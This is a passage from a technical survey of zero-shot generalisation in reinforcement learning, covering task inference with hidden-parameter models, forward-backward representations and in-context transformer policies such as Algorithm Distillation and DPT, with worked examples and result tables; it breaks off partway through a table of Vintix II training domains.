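Other researchers have dropped regret altogether. DiCode, a system by Mitsides and colleagues, has a language model write new levels as program code for Craftax, a survival game with a long sequence of skills to master. It picks which existing level to build on by its learnability, and shows the language model how well the student is doing. Its students had a 17% higher average return than the strongest baseline, and sometimes won late-game fights that students trained with earlier methods never won. DiCode keeps the teacher and the student, but without the minimax-regret objective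 it loses the equilibrium guarantee.

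## Inferring a representation of the task from experience

In task inference, the agent uses a few transitions to estimate the hidden parameters of a new environment, or a learned vector that represents them, and a single policy takes the estimate as an extra input. For example, a robot that has learned to swing bats of several lengths and masses can use the start of a swing to estimate the length and mass of a new bat. Unlike worst-case training, task inference requires data from the new environment and does not guarantee a minimum return, but it avoids much of the caution of worst-case policies.

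### Hidden-parameter MDPs

*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) introduced the formal model, a contextual MDP in which a low-dimensional hidden parameter θ enters the transition function T(s′ | s, a, θ). The reward function is the same for every task instance (one particular bat, for example), and the agent knows when one instance ends and the next begins.

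The hidden θ makes the problem partially observable, but it is easier than most POMDPs because θ never changes within an instance, so every transition is evidence about the same value.

The agent does not know in advance how θ affects the physics, or even how many numbers θ contains. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris learn both from recorded data. For each action, their model predicts the change in each dimension d of the state as a weighted sum:

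s′_d − s_d = f₁(s) + w₂ f₂(s) + w₃ f₃(s) + … + noise

All instances share the functions f, but each instance has its own weights w, which serve as θ. The first function always has weight 1, so it describes the average physics of the family. The model also learns on/off switches that determine which weights matter for each dimension and action. Each f is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a smooth curve with error bars.

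Learning the functions and switches takes a large batch of data from several instances. After that, a new instance leaves only the weights unknown. The prediction is linear in the weights, so the agent can keep an exact Gaussian belief about them and update it after each transition. With one unknown weight, noise variance σ², and Δ as the observed change minus the average physics, the update is:

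- new precision = old precision + f² / σ²
- new (precision × mean) = old (precision × mean) + f Δ / σ²

Suppose the belief starts with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is 0.25, f is 2 in the current state, and Δ is 1. The precision (one divided by the variance) rises from 1 to 17, and the mean moves to 8/17, or about 0.47. A single transition has cut the standard deviation from 1 to 0.24. If f had been 0, the belief would not have changed, just as a robot learns nothing about a floor's friction while standing still.

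They first tested the model on cartpole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, with data from seven combinations of pole mass and length. Then they gave it 50 transitions from each of 25 combinations and measured its prediction error on other transitions. Its squared error for the pole's angular velocity was about a sixth that of one model fitted to all the data together, and about a fifteenth that of a model fitted to the 50 transitions alone. Although nobody had labelled the weights, one rose with both the pole's mass and its length, and another with mass only.

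However, knowing the pole's mass and length is useless for control here, because the best action for every pole is to push towards the side it is falling to. Acrobot, a double pendulum that must swing itself upright, is a better test, since a policy for one pair of masses generally does badly on another. Over 16 mass settings, the agent with the hidden-parameter model came close to the best achievable performance after 5 episodes, while an agent that started from an average model took 15. This was not zero-shot generalisation, though, because the agent retrained its policy between episodes, partly in simulation.

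### Doing without retraining

Another practical problem with the first model was that training required every instance to visit the same combinations of states and actions. Killian, Konidaris and colleagues (2017) set out to fix this in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*. An experimenter can perhaps drive several robots to identical positions but cannot do the equivalent with patients, and one of the paper's test problems was choosing HIV treatments for simulated patients.

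Killian and colleagues' version passes the latent vector w into a neural network together with the state and action, so the effect of w on the physics can vary by state. The network is Bayesian, with a probability distribution over its weights, so it can estimate how uncertain its predictions are. For a new instance, the agent acts for one exploratory episode and adjusts w, with the network frozen, until the predictions fit what it observed. It then makes small updates to the network. They found that the two kinds of update had to be balanced, because the network ignored w after large updates to its weights and ignored the state after large updates to w.

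In some instances of a two-dimensional navigation problem, the directions of movement were reversed and the wall was in a different place. After one exploratory episode, the new model led to better policies than four alternatives, including an average model and learning from scratch. But the agent still had to train a policy for each instance on episodes that it simulated with the network.

Direct policy transfer, which Yao and co-authors proposed in 2018, trains a policy π(a | s, w) in advance and only has to find w at test time, during a single episode. *Single Episode Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes the drawback that this method needs an optimal policy for every training instance. Most later methods avoid this requirement by giving the policy an estimate of the task from the start and training it across all instances with ordinary reinforcement learning.

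A generalised hidden-parameter MDP has several latent variables, which can affect the reward as well as the dynamics. A robot that must sort heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right needs this, because an object's hidden mass affects both where the object should go and how the arm moves.

### Estimating known parameters

When training in a simulator, the developer knows the true mass and friction in every episode, so the simplest way to identify them is supervised learning. UP-OSI (2017), short for universal policy with online system identification, first trains a policy that receives the true parameters as inputs. A second network then learns to predict those parameters from the last few states and actions, and its predictions replace the true values at test time. This network trains partly on episodes in which the policy acted on its estimates, because a wrong estimate leads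 the robot into states it would not otherwise reach.

*PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a world model and trains its policy on episodes imagined with that model. It adds a recurrent network that estimates the hidden parameter from the history, and feeds the estimate into the world model, the policy and the value network. Its return averaged 669 across five simulated control tasks, against 473 for plain Dreamer. The gap was largest for the sorting robot, at 555 against 168. Plain Dreamer already has a memory, so in principle it could have inferred the object's mass without the added network.

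In the ablations, training the world model to predict the parameter was not enough. Adding only a prediction output to Dreamer gave an average score of 442, slightly worse than unmodified Dreamer. Feeding that prediction to the other networks as well brought the average back up to 473, and only the version with the separate recurrent estimator did much better. In the ball-throwing task, however, the method scored 789, below the 946 of SAC, a standard algorithm with no world model.

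Supervised identification requires a list of the parameters that can vary. Pinto and colleagues objected to EPOpt because no developer can list them all, and the same objection applies here. The remaining methods learn what to identify from the data.

### Learning the representation by prediction

A task encoder g turns recent transitions into a vector c, and a second network f uses c to predict what happens next. Training adjusts both to reduce the error

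‖s′ − f(s, a, c)‖²

Suppose the same push moves a robot 1 metre on a dry floor and 3 metres on ice, and one floor in five is ice. Without c, the best single prediction is 1.4 metres, with an average squared error of 0.64. A c that separates the two floors reduces the error to 0, so the encoder learns to separate them without friction labels.

This kind of training has two weaknesses. The vector encodes anything that improves predictions, including quantities that don't affect the best action, such as the pole length in cartpole. If f predicts only states, c contains nothing about a hidden goal, so the network must also predict rewards when the goal varies.

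A single vector also doesn't tell the policy how reliable the estimate is, and the robot needs to know this to decide whether to test the floor. VariBAD, the neural approximation to Bayes-optimal behaviour by Zintgraf and colleagues, therefore uses a distribution. A recurrent encoder reads the history and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian belief q_t(m) over a latent variable m. A decoder uses m to predict the states and rewards of the whole episode, including the part that has not happened yet. At each step t, training maximises

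E over m from q_t of [log p(states and rewards of the episode | m)] − KL(q_t ‖ q_{t−1})

The first term rewards beliefs that predict well. The second penalises large changes from the previous belief, which acts as the prior, as in Bayes's rule. The policy receives the current state and the mean and variance, so it can learn to act differently when the belief is uncertain.

PEARL, which Rakelly and co-authors introduced in 2019, also keeps a Gaussian belief but acts by posterior sampling, drawing one value of m from the belief for each episode. The belief is a product of Gaussian factors, one per transition, so precisions add as in the weight update above and the order of the transitions does not matter. The encoder learns from the value network's errors instead of from predicting transitions, which encourages it to keep only what affects returns. PEARL can also reuse old data, so it needs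 far fewer environment steps.

On the example floor, posterior sampling works poorly for a single episode. The robot would assume the floor is dry and run in 80% of episodes, and assume it is icy and walk in the rest, for an average return of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6. A policy conditioned on the whole belief can learn to test the floor first and get a return of 7.8. The difference shrinks over many episodes on the same floor, since running once is enough to reveal the surface.

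### Function encoders

Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, replace the encoder network with a formula. They treat whatever varies between tasks as a function f, which may be the transition function, the reward function or an opponent's policy. They write each f as a weighted sum of shared basis functions, f(x) ≈ c₁g₁(x) + c₂g₂(x) + …, and use the coefficients c as the representation of the task. This resembles the original hidden-parameter model, but it uses neural networks instead of Gaussian processes and finds the coefficients differently.

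If the basis functions are orthonormal (the average of g₁g₂ over the inputs is 0, and the averages of g₁² and g₂² are 1), each coefficient is an inner product, which the agent can estimate by averaging over data:

cᵢ ≈ average of f(x) gᵢ(x)

Take a small cart on a gentle slope with some drag. Its speed v is either +1 (forwards) or −1 (backwards), and the change in speed over one step is f(v) = 0.4 − 0.3v. The slope contributes 0.4, and the drag always opposes the motion. Let the basis functions be g₁(v) = 1 and g₂(v) = v, which are orthonormal if the two speeds are equally common. The change is 0.1 at v = 1 and 0.7 at v = −1, so with one observation at each speed:

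- c₁ = (0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) / 2 = 0.4
- c₂ = (0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1)) / 2 = −0.3

The policy then receives the pair (0.4, −0.3) as its description of this cart.

The averages are correct only if the data cover the inputs evenly. With three observations at v = 1 and one at v = −1, they give c₁ = 0.25 and c₂ = −0.1, which is wrong even though every observation was exact. Ingebrand and colleagues suggest reweighting the data to correct for uneven coverage. Least squares is another remedy. It looks for the coefficients that best fit the observations, by solving

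(GᵀG) c = Gᵀf

where each row of G contains the basis values at one observation. For the four uneven observations, GᵀG has rows (4, 2) and (2, 4), and Gᵀf is (1.0, −0.4). The solution is (0.4, −0.3), as it should be. Neither method works if all four observations have v = 1. Any pair of coefficients that adds up to 0.1 then fits the data, and the agent can't tell the slope from the drag.

Ingebrand and colleagues learn the basis starting from randomly initialised networks. For each training task, they compute the coefficients from data, reconstruct f from them, and adjust the networks to reduce the reconstruction error. They don't force the basis to be orthonormal, but found that it gets closer to orthonormal during training. Because the coefficients are averages that are linear in f, a new task that is a mixture of training tasks gets the same mixture of their coefficients. If the basis can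 represent the training tasks, it can also represent any linear combination of them. This guarantee doesn't extend to the policy, which still has to choose good actions for coefficients that didn't occur in training.

Their first experiment tested prediction on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with varied limb lengths, friction and motor strength. It supplied 5,000 transitions from each new body as a prompt. The function encoder had a 19.7% lower squared error than a transformer that read example transitions directly, and a version that learned only the difference from the average body had a 37.5% lower error. Compared with a plain network that ignored the prompt, the basic encoder took 5% longer to train and the transformer 194% longer. However, the hardware favoured the encoder, because on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory the transformers in these experiments could take in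 only 200 to 400 examples, while the encoder averaged over all of them.

The control experiments are weaker evidence of generalisation. In a version of Ms. Pacman with a hidden goal location, the function encoder reached the goal about 20% more often than the multi-task algorithms, but training had included every goal. In a game of tag, it did as well as an agent that received its opponent's identity as a label, but the opponents came from a league the agent had trained against. The experiments therefore show that a policy can use the coefficients to tell familiar tasks apart, but they don't test unfamiliar tasks.

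### Forward-backward representations for new rewards

When the physics stays the same and only the reward is new, an agent can prepare for many rewards in advance. Forward-backward (FB) representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, are learned from recorded transitions that contain no rewards. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*.

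Let M(s, a, s⁺) be the expected number of future visits to state s⁺, with later visits discounted, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. This quantity is called the successor measure. The value of an action, Q, is the reward in each state multiplied by the visits to it:

Q(s, a) = sum over s⁺ of r(s⁺) M(s, a, s⁺)

M depends on the physics and on the policy but not on the reward, so the agent can learn it beforehand. A full table of M would be far too large, so FB approximates it with two learned vectors:

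M(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) ρ(s⁺)

Here ρ(s⁺) is how often s⁺ appears in the data. The forward vector F summarises where an action leads, the backward vector B describes a state as a destination, and z labels one of many policies. Substituting this into the formula for Q gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z, where z = E[r(s) B(s)]

The expectation is an average over states from the data that someone has labelled with the new reward. In each state s, policy z takes the action a with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. The same vector z therefore describes the reward and selects the policy for it.

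Suppose four equally common states have B vectors (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), and only the third has a reward, of 1. Then z = (0, 0.25). If F is (3, 1) for turning left and (2, 2) for turning right, the two actions score 0.25 and 0.5, so the robot turns right. If the reward were in the first state instead, z would be (0.25, 0) and, with the same F, the robot would turn left.

Training uses a Bellman equation for visits to a state s⁺. The number of visits is 1 if the next state is s⁺ and 0 otherwise, plus γ times the visits to s⁺ expected from the next state onwards. The algorithm draws many values of z and adjusts F and B until their products satisfy this equation.

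The formula for z is the function encoder's inner product, with the components of B as the basis functions, and it has the same limits. FB can represent only rewards that are linear combinations of those components, and it needs reward labels, of which Bobrin and colleagues used 10,000.

Several newer methods find z by least squares. Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026), in *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, found a weakness in this step when rewards are rare. In such tasks, fewer than 1% of the labelled states have any reward, and the fit gives some weight to every component of the state vectors, including those that match the rewarded states only by chance. They added a training penalty that pushes each state's vector to concentrate on a few components. Over 20 simulated control tasks, the average return was 714 with the penalty, 661 without it and 648 for FB. Over 45 harder navigation and manipulation tasks, the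 success rates were 48%, 38% and 39% respectively. FB was still far ahead in the exploration version of a maze task, at 52% against 27%.

### Adapting forward-backward models to new dynamics

FB assumes that the dynamics never change. If the training data mix several environments, F learns an average of their futures. Bobrin and colleagues demonstrate this in a grid of four rooms whose doors and walls move between layouts, while the agent sees only its coordinates. FB reaches the goal when trained on one layout, but when trained on a mixture it produces a policy that tries to walk through walls because some of the layouts had doors there.

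Jeen dealt with hidden dynamics by giving both F and B a memory of recent observations and actions. Bobrin and colleagues use an explicit task encoder. Their first method, Belief-FB, has two stages:

1. A transformer reads a set of transitions, without rewards and in no particular order, and outputs a vector h. It trains by predicting next states from h, the current state and the action.
2. FB training then runs as usual, except that F receives h together with z. The backward vector B stays the same for all environments, because giving it h as well made the results worse.

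At test time, a random policy first collects a short trajectory from the new environment. The transformer computes h from this trajectory, the reward labels give z, and no weights change.

The second method, Rotation-FB, also changes which policies FB trains. Ordinary FB draws z equally from all directions, so policies for conflicting layouts share the same directions. Rotation-FB draws z from a cone around h, whose width is set by a parameter κ, so that each layout mostly has its own region. Cones that are too wide overlap, while cones that are too narrow give each environment too little variety of policies.

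Bobrin and colleagues tested both on layouts and wind directions not seen in training. Four-Rooms and Point-mass, a maze with continuous movement, are scored on reaching goals. Ant-Wind, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks in a side wind, is scored on return. HILP, a related method, learns a vector for each state so that the distance between two vectors matches the number of steps between the states.

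| Method | Four-Rooms, training layouts | Four-Rooms, new layouts | Point-mass, new layouts | Ant-Wind, new winds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 250 |
| FB | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 |
| HILP | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 410 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 |

Much of the gain already appears on the training layouts, where plain FB scores only 0.25, so FB can't tell apart even the environments it has seen. Another baseline, given the true identity of each training environment as a label, scored 0.90 on the training layouts of Four-Rooms and 0.10 on new ones, because a label for a known layout contains no information about an unknown one. The encoder generalises better because it gives similar environments similar vectors. In Ant-Wind, the vectors lay almost exactly on a circle, in the order of the wind directions,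 and those for the four unseen directions fell in the right places on it.

The encoder needed a whole episode of about 100 steps to work well. Performance rose with the number of training environments up to about 25 and then levelled off.

The theory behind the method is less convincing than the experiments. Bobrin and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most

3R / (1 − γ) × (approximation error + training error)

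where R is the largest possible reward. The approximation error can only grow as a single model covers more environments, and the cones are meant to stop this growth by separating them. With rewards between 0 and 1, though, no regret can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the bound says nothing unless the combined error is below one third. The proof for the cones also assumes that each one has its own separate parameters for F and B. In the actual method, all environments share one B.

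### DALI: task inference in a world model

Unlike FB, a world model simulates the future step by step, and a hidden mass or gravity makes every simulated step wrong. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) introduces DALI, which adds a task encoder to DreamerV3, a later version of the Dreamer algorithm. DreamerV3's recurrent state could hold information about gravity, but it has a fixed size and must also track everything that is moving. DALI's encoder is a separate transformer that reads only a short window of recent observations and actions, and it learns by predicting the next observation.

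Röder and colleagues prove that a short window of experience can contain nearly all the information the agent could get about the hidden parameters. This holds if the agent explores enough for different parameters to produce visibly different behaviour, and if the influence of past states fades quickly. With typical values, they calculate a window of about 64 steps, compared with 1,000 for a whole episode. They acknowledge that the theorem does not establish whether the policy will use this information well.

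They tried two ways of supplying the task vector. The deep version feeds it to every part of the world model and the policy, and the shallow version only to the part that encodes observations. They report results only for the shallow version, which performed consistently well, perhaps because it limits the damage from a noisy estimate. An optional second loss keeps the task vector and the world model's state predictable from each other. This loss helped in Ball-in-Cup, a task in which the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, and mostly hurt in Walker, where a simulated body has to walk.

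Training covered gravity from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s², along with a range of string lengths or motor strengths. The table gives the better DALI variant's scores in each task outside the training range, with gravity as low as 0.98 and as high as 19.6 m/s². Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, and 1 is roughly the best possible. The baselines are DreamerV3 with domain randomisation and two versions of Dreamer that receive the true parameters.

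| Test | Domain randomisation | True parameters, shallow | True parameters, deep | DALI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-Cup, numerical inputs | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Ball-in-Cup, camera images | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Walker, numerical inputs | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

In Ball-in-Cup, DALI scored almost twice as high as the domain-randomised baseline, which is a fair comparison because the baseline has a memory. But a randomly chosen DALI run beat a randomly chosen baseline run only a little more than 60% of the time, so the runs varied a great deal. Within the training range, all the methods scored between 0.92 and 0.97, which left little for a task encoder to improve.

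Surprisingly, DALI also beat the agents that knew the true gravity and string length. Röder and colleagues suggest that those agents overfit to the training values. Their networks had never processed a gravity of 19.6 as an input, whereas DALI's encoder responds to how the ball moves. In Walker with camera images, however, an agent with the true parameters did better, scoring 0.78 against DALI's 0.76.

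To see what the vector contained, they changed one of its eight components and used the world model to predict how the ball would swing freely. Changing the most influential component made the predicted ball swing faster and on a shorter string, as if gravity had also increased. That component therefore mixed two physical quantities, which is a natural result of training by prediction because the period of a small swing depends only on the ratio of gravity to string length.

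## Transformer policies that adapt from their interaction history

Task inference methods keep the encoder separate from the policy, whereas in-context reinforcement learning uses one sequence model for both. The model takes the raw history as input and outputs the next action.

Transformer policies that adapt from their interaction history are attractive because the developer only has to supply a varied collection of training tasks, without defining what distinguishes them. Supervised identification needs a list of the parameters that can vary, and an encoder trained by prediction needs someone to choose what it should predict. Adapting to a new task also takes little computation, because it requires forward passes through the network but no gradient computations. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual hypothesis, that the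 trained network carries out some reinforcement-learning algorithm in its forward pass. Under this hypothesis, the developer doesn't write the algorithm, but the way they train the network determines which one it learns.

### RL²: maximising reward over several episodes

Duan and co-authors introduced the ancestor of these methods, RL² (fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning), in 2016. An ordinary learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights of a recurrent network over many tasks. Within one task, the network adapts quickly by changing only its internal memory, which carries over between episodes and resets when the task changes.

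Training maximises the total reward over all E episodes in the same task:

E over θ of [ sum over episodes e = 1 … E, and steps t, of r_{e,t} ]

Because the sum covers every episode, a policy gets more reward if it learns something in the first episode and uses it in the others. In the floor example, the best policy for five episodes tests the surface once, in the first episode. The objective contains no term for floors or friction, so the same training would work if the hidden variable were a goal or an opponent.

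RL² needs a great deal of interaction during training. Moeini and colleagues note that early methods of this kind did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks.

### Algorithm Distillation: imitating a learner

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang et al., 2022) showed how to train such a policy from recorded data alone. As a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains on one task, its log records behaviour that goes from clumsy to skilled. A transformer trained to predict each action in that log from everything before it has to infer how good the current policy is and how the algorithm will improve it next.

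The loss is the usual one for predicting the next item in a sequence:

L = − sum over tasks n and steps t of log p(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t)

Here o_t is the current observation, and h_{t−1} is everything the source algorithm saw and did before it, including earlier episodes.

```
Training
  for each training task:
      run the source algorithm until it has learned the task
      save its whole learning history
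  repeat:
      pick a stretch of one history that spans several episodes
      predict each action in it from what came before
      adjust the transformer to reduce L

New task, weights frozen
  start with an empty history
  at each step:
      sample an action from p(a | history, observation)
      add the observation, action and reward to the history
```

The transformer's input has to span several episodes because a learning algorithm hardly changes its policy within one. In a grid-world test, Laskin and colleagues saw the first signs of improvement when the input covered about one episode, and near-optimal learning when it covered two to four.

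Algorithm Distillation's main test environments hide the goal. In one, an agent in a 9 × 9 room sees only its own position and must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 6,561 combinations of the two locations, and training covered fewer than 2,000. Algorithm Distillation came close to the best possible return on tasks it had mostly never seen. It matched RL², which had trained for a billion steps, across the grid worlds and came within 13% of RL² in a 3D maze with camera images. A transformer trained only on the finished experts' behaviour failed to explore or improve in most settings, so Algorithm Distillation's advantage came from training on the record of learning.

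The distilled policy also learned from fewer steps than its source algorithm. The source algorithm ran up to 100 copies of the agent in parallel, and the transformer learned from each copy's log separately, so it needed only one stream of experience to make similar progress. Training on only every tenth episode of a log also makes the policy learn faster, because behaviour improves more from one recorded episode to the next. The source algorithms still reached slightly higher final returns, using a separate network for each task.

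Laskin and colleagues name long episodes as the main limitation. Their episodes lasted 20 to 50 steps, but most environments of interest have far longer ones, and processing several of those as input takes a lot of compute. A distilled policy also inherits its source algorithm's way of exploring. An algorithm that trains on a single floor does not need to keep testing it, so a transformer that imitates its logs is unlikely to learn to test the floor first.

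### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer: predicting the best action

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which is trained without learning histories. The transformer learns to predict the best action in a given state from a set of transitions that all come from one task, without being told which task it is. The developer knows the training tasks and can therefore compute an optimal policy for each one, which supplies the correct action.

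L = − sum over j of log p(a* | s, D_j)

Here s is the query state, a* is the optimal action there, and D_j contains the first j transitions of the dataset D. Summing over j trains the transformer to handle few transitions as well as many. Each transition records the state, action, reward and next state, so the order of the transitions does not matter.

```
Training
  repeat:
      sample a task and a dataset D of transitions from it
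      sample a state s and look up the optimal action a* there
      adjust the transformer to reduce L

New task, weights frozen
  with a prompt:     D = the prompt; take the likeliest action
  without a prompt:  D = empty; sample actions, and add each
                     finished episode to D
```

Lee and colleagues tested DPT in a 10 × 10 room with a hidden goal, prompting it with random behaviour that had earned an average return of 1.1. On 20 goals absent from training, DPT's average return was 61.5, and it went straight to the goal whenever the prompt contained a step onto it. Algorithm Distillation did worse with the same random data because it is trained to improve on the behaviour in its input rather than to jump directly to the best policy.

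Without a prompt, DPT explored well even though its loss has no exploration term. Lee and colleagues tested it on bandits, problems in which each episode is a single choice among several levers with noisy rewards. With five levers, it matched UCB and Thompson sampling, two classical algorithms that balance exploration and exploitation. When the levers' rewards depended on shared hidden features, DPT nearly matched an algorithm that received those features as input, although DPT's training data came from a method that ignored them.

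DPT's main requirement is the optimal action for each training task. Lee and colleagues found that labels from agents trained with PPO worked almost as well, which makes training data easier to produce.

### The posterior-sampling theorem

A simple identity explains why a model trained only to predict optimal actions explores. If the transformer fits its training data perfectly, its output is

p(a* | s, D) = sum over θ of p(θ | D) π*_θ(a* | s)

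where π*_θ is the optimal policy for task θ. For a single decision, sampling from this sum amounts to the posterior sampling that PEARL performs with an explicit belief. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* describes the process as three implicit moves: the transformer forms the posterior, samples a task and follows that task's optimal policy. As D grows, the posterior concentrates on the true task and the actions improve.

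The identity is enough for bandits, but not for longer episodes. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be at the left or right end of a corridor. A policy that samples afresh at every step keeps switching between left and right and makes little progress. Posterior sampling draws one task and keeps it for the whole episode. In their theoretical analysis, Lee and colleagues therefore give the transformer an extra input that lists the states visited so far in the episode and the actions taken there. During training, those actions are optimal for the same task as the label. After one step to the left, the transformer then continues as if the goal were on the left.

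The theorem needs four conditions:

1. Training includes the extra input.
2. The training distribution covers every combination of states and datasets that the theorem is about.
3. The transformer reproduces the training distribution exactly.
4. Whoever collected the datasets chose actions from the observed data alone, with no private knowledge of the task.

Under these conditions, for any task and any dataset D, the transformer's trajectories have exactly the same distribution as those of posterior sampling with the training tasks as its prior. The proof multiplies the transformer's action probabilities over an episode. By the chain rule, the product equals

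sum over θ of p(θ | D) × π*_θ(a₁ | s₁) × π*_θ(a₂ | s₂) × …

which is the probability of those actions if the agent draws one θ at the start and keeps it.

The fourth condition excludes expert demonstrations. An expert who knows where the goal is walks to it, so a transformer trained on such data learns to infer the goal from the actions themselves. It could then treat its own early guesses as expert actions. Lee and colleagues found that a model trained on datasets with many expert actions behaved more conservatively.

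The theorem also implies a limit on regret. In an MDP with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the total expected regret over K episodes is at most of the order of

C × H^{3/2} × S × √(AK)

up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per episode shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K. C is an upper bound on how much likelier any task is at test time than in training. If the test includes a task that training could never produce, C is infinite and the guarantee disappears. Lee and colleagues also left the extra input out of their experiments on longer episodes, where DPT only approximates posterior sampling.

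Even when the theorem holds exactly, posterior sampling is not the best possible policy. On the example floor, the training label is always "run" or "walk", so DPT never learns to test. Like PEARL, it averages 5.6 in a single episode. Over five episodes it averages about 8.0 per episode, while a policy that tests once averages 8.6.

### AMAGO: reinforcement learning with a long memory

A policy trained to maximise its return can learn to test its environment, because testing raises the return. Grigsby, Fan and Zhu introduced AMAGO in 2023. It goes back to the RL² objective but uses a transformer with a long memory. Moeini and colleagues classify its training algorithm as a modified DDPG, a method that can learn from old data in a buffer. AMAGO trains a value function Q and a policy π that both depend on the whole history h.

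In simplified form, for each discount factor γ in a chosen set, training reduces two losses:

- value loss = ( Q_γ(h_t, a_t) − [ r_t + γ Q_γ(h_{t+1}, π_γ(h_{t+1})) ] )²
- policy loss = − Q_γ(h_t, π_γ(h_t))

The first is the Bellman equation with the history in place of the state. The second pushes the policy towards actions with a high estimated value.

```
repeat:
    act in a random training task, with the history as input
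    store the whole trial in a buffer
    draw old trials from the buffer
    adjust the transformer, Q and π to reduce both losses,
        summed over all the discount factors
```

Using several discount factors helps with the long delay between discovering something and being rewarded for it. If the reward comes 40 steps later, a discount factor of 0.9 gives it a weight of 0.015, so the agent has almost no incentive to explore. With 0.99 the weight is 0.67, but value estimates over such long horizons are harder to learn. Training on many factors at once gives the network easier targets alongside the hard ones.

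Moeini and colleagues report that long-memory transformers make reinforcement learning considerably less stable, and most of the changes to the standard algorithms address this. The second version of AMAGO, from 2024, made the losses independent of the size of the returns, which helps when one model trains on tasks with very different reward scales. Unlike Algorithm Distillation and DPT, training transformers with reinforcement learning usually requires live access to the training environments.

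### Can a transformer run a learning algorithm?

Algorithm Distillation and DPT show that a transformer can behave like a learning algorithm, and theorists have asked whether it can also implement one. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) shows that transformers can approximate several classical exploration methods, including LinUCB and Thompson sampling for linear bandits and UCB-VI for MDPs.

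Later papers construct exact weights for temporal-difference (TD) learning, the basic method for learning values from experience. Suppose the value of a state is V(s) = w · x(s), where x(s) is a list of features and w is a list of weights to learn. For each transition i, TD learning computes the error in the Bellman equation,

δ_i = r_i + γ w · x(s′_i) − w · x(s_i)

and then changes w by (α/n) × (sum over i of δ_i x(s_i)), where α is the step size and n is the number of transitions.

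Attention has a similar structure. An attention layer scores each item in its input against a query and adds up the items' contents, weighted by the scores. Suppose each item is one transition and the query contains the current w. In linear attention, a simplified form that uses the raw scores as weights, a suitable choice of parameters makes the score of item i equal to δ_i and its content equal to α x(s_i). The layer then outputs the TD update. For example, with one transition that has reward 1, γ = 0.5, x(s) = (1, 0), x(s′) = (0, 1) and w = (0, 2), the score is 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 2. With α = 0.2, the update changes w to (0.4, 2).

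Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, credit Wang and co-authors with this result for estimating the value of a fixed policy, and extend it to SARSA and actor-critic, which also improve the policy. They trained a single layer of linear attention to reproduce the SARSA update on 5,000 random MDPs, each with nine states and four actions. The trained weights matched the theoretical ones almost perfectly, and on 100 new MDPs the transformer's returns closely followed SARSA's. A single head of softmax attention, the kind ordinary transformers use, did worse than SARSA.

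SARSA improves the policy that generated the data, whereas Q-learning can learn a good policy from a bad one's data, because its target uses the best next action instead of the one the agent took. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) implements Q-learning in two transformer layers. The first uses softmax attention to approximate choosing the best next action, and the second performs the update. Softmax takes an average weighted towards the best action, and lowering its temperature τ brings the result closer to true Q-learning. However, the worst-case number of training steps grows as 1/τ⁵, so halving τ multiplies it by 32. After training on 46.4 million random MDPs, again with nine states and four actions, the model chose the same best action as Q-learning nearly every time.

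*One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses non-linear attention in which each layer performs one TD step, so a deeper transformer runs more steps. The paper applies this to simulated robot-arm tasks, but only to estimate the value of a fixed policy, and the estimates contain a constant offset.

These results don't yet explain Algorithm Distillation or DPT. The transformers of Liang and Lai and of Mo and colleagues take the current weights w and ready-made features as input and are trained to output the updated weights, from which ordinary code computes the actions. When Liang and Lai replaced one precomputed quantity in the actor-critic input with raw features, the transformer no longer recovered the exact update. The convergence proofs also hold only when training starts close to a solution. So a transformer can implement a TD or Q-learning step, but it is still unknown whether one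 trained to predict actions from raw transitions does so.

### Vintix II: one model for ten domains

The experiments above used small, separate families of tasks. Vintix (2025) applied Algorithm Distillation to several domains at once but did poorly on new tasks. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) switched to DPT and trained a transformer with 928 million parameters on 709.7 million transitions from 209 tasks in ten domains, keeping 46 further tasks for testing.

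| Domain | What the agent controls | Training tasks | Transitions (millions) | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial-Benchmark | An industrial plant | 16 | 72.0 | Setpoints above the training range |
| Bi-DexHands | Two robot hands | 15 | 31.7 | Other tasks, such as opening a door inward |
| Meta-World | A robot arm | 45 | 67.0 | Other tasks, such as unlocking a door |
| Kinetix | Objects in 2D physics puzzles | 42 | 62.8 | Other puzzles |
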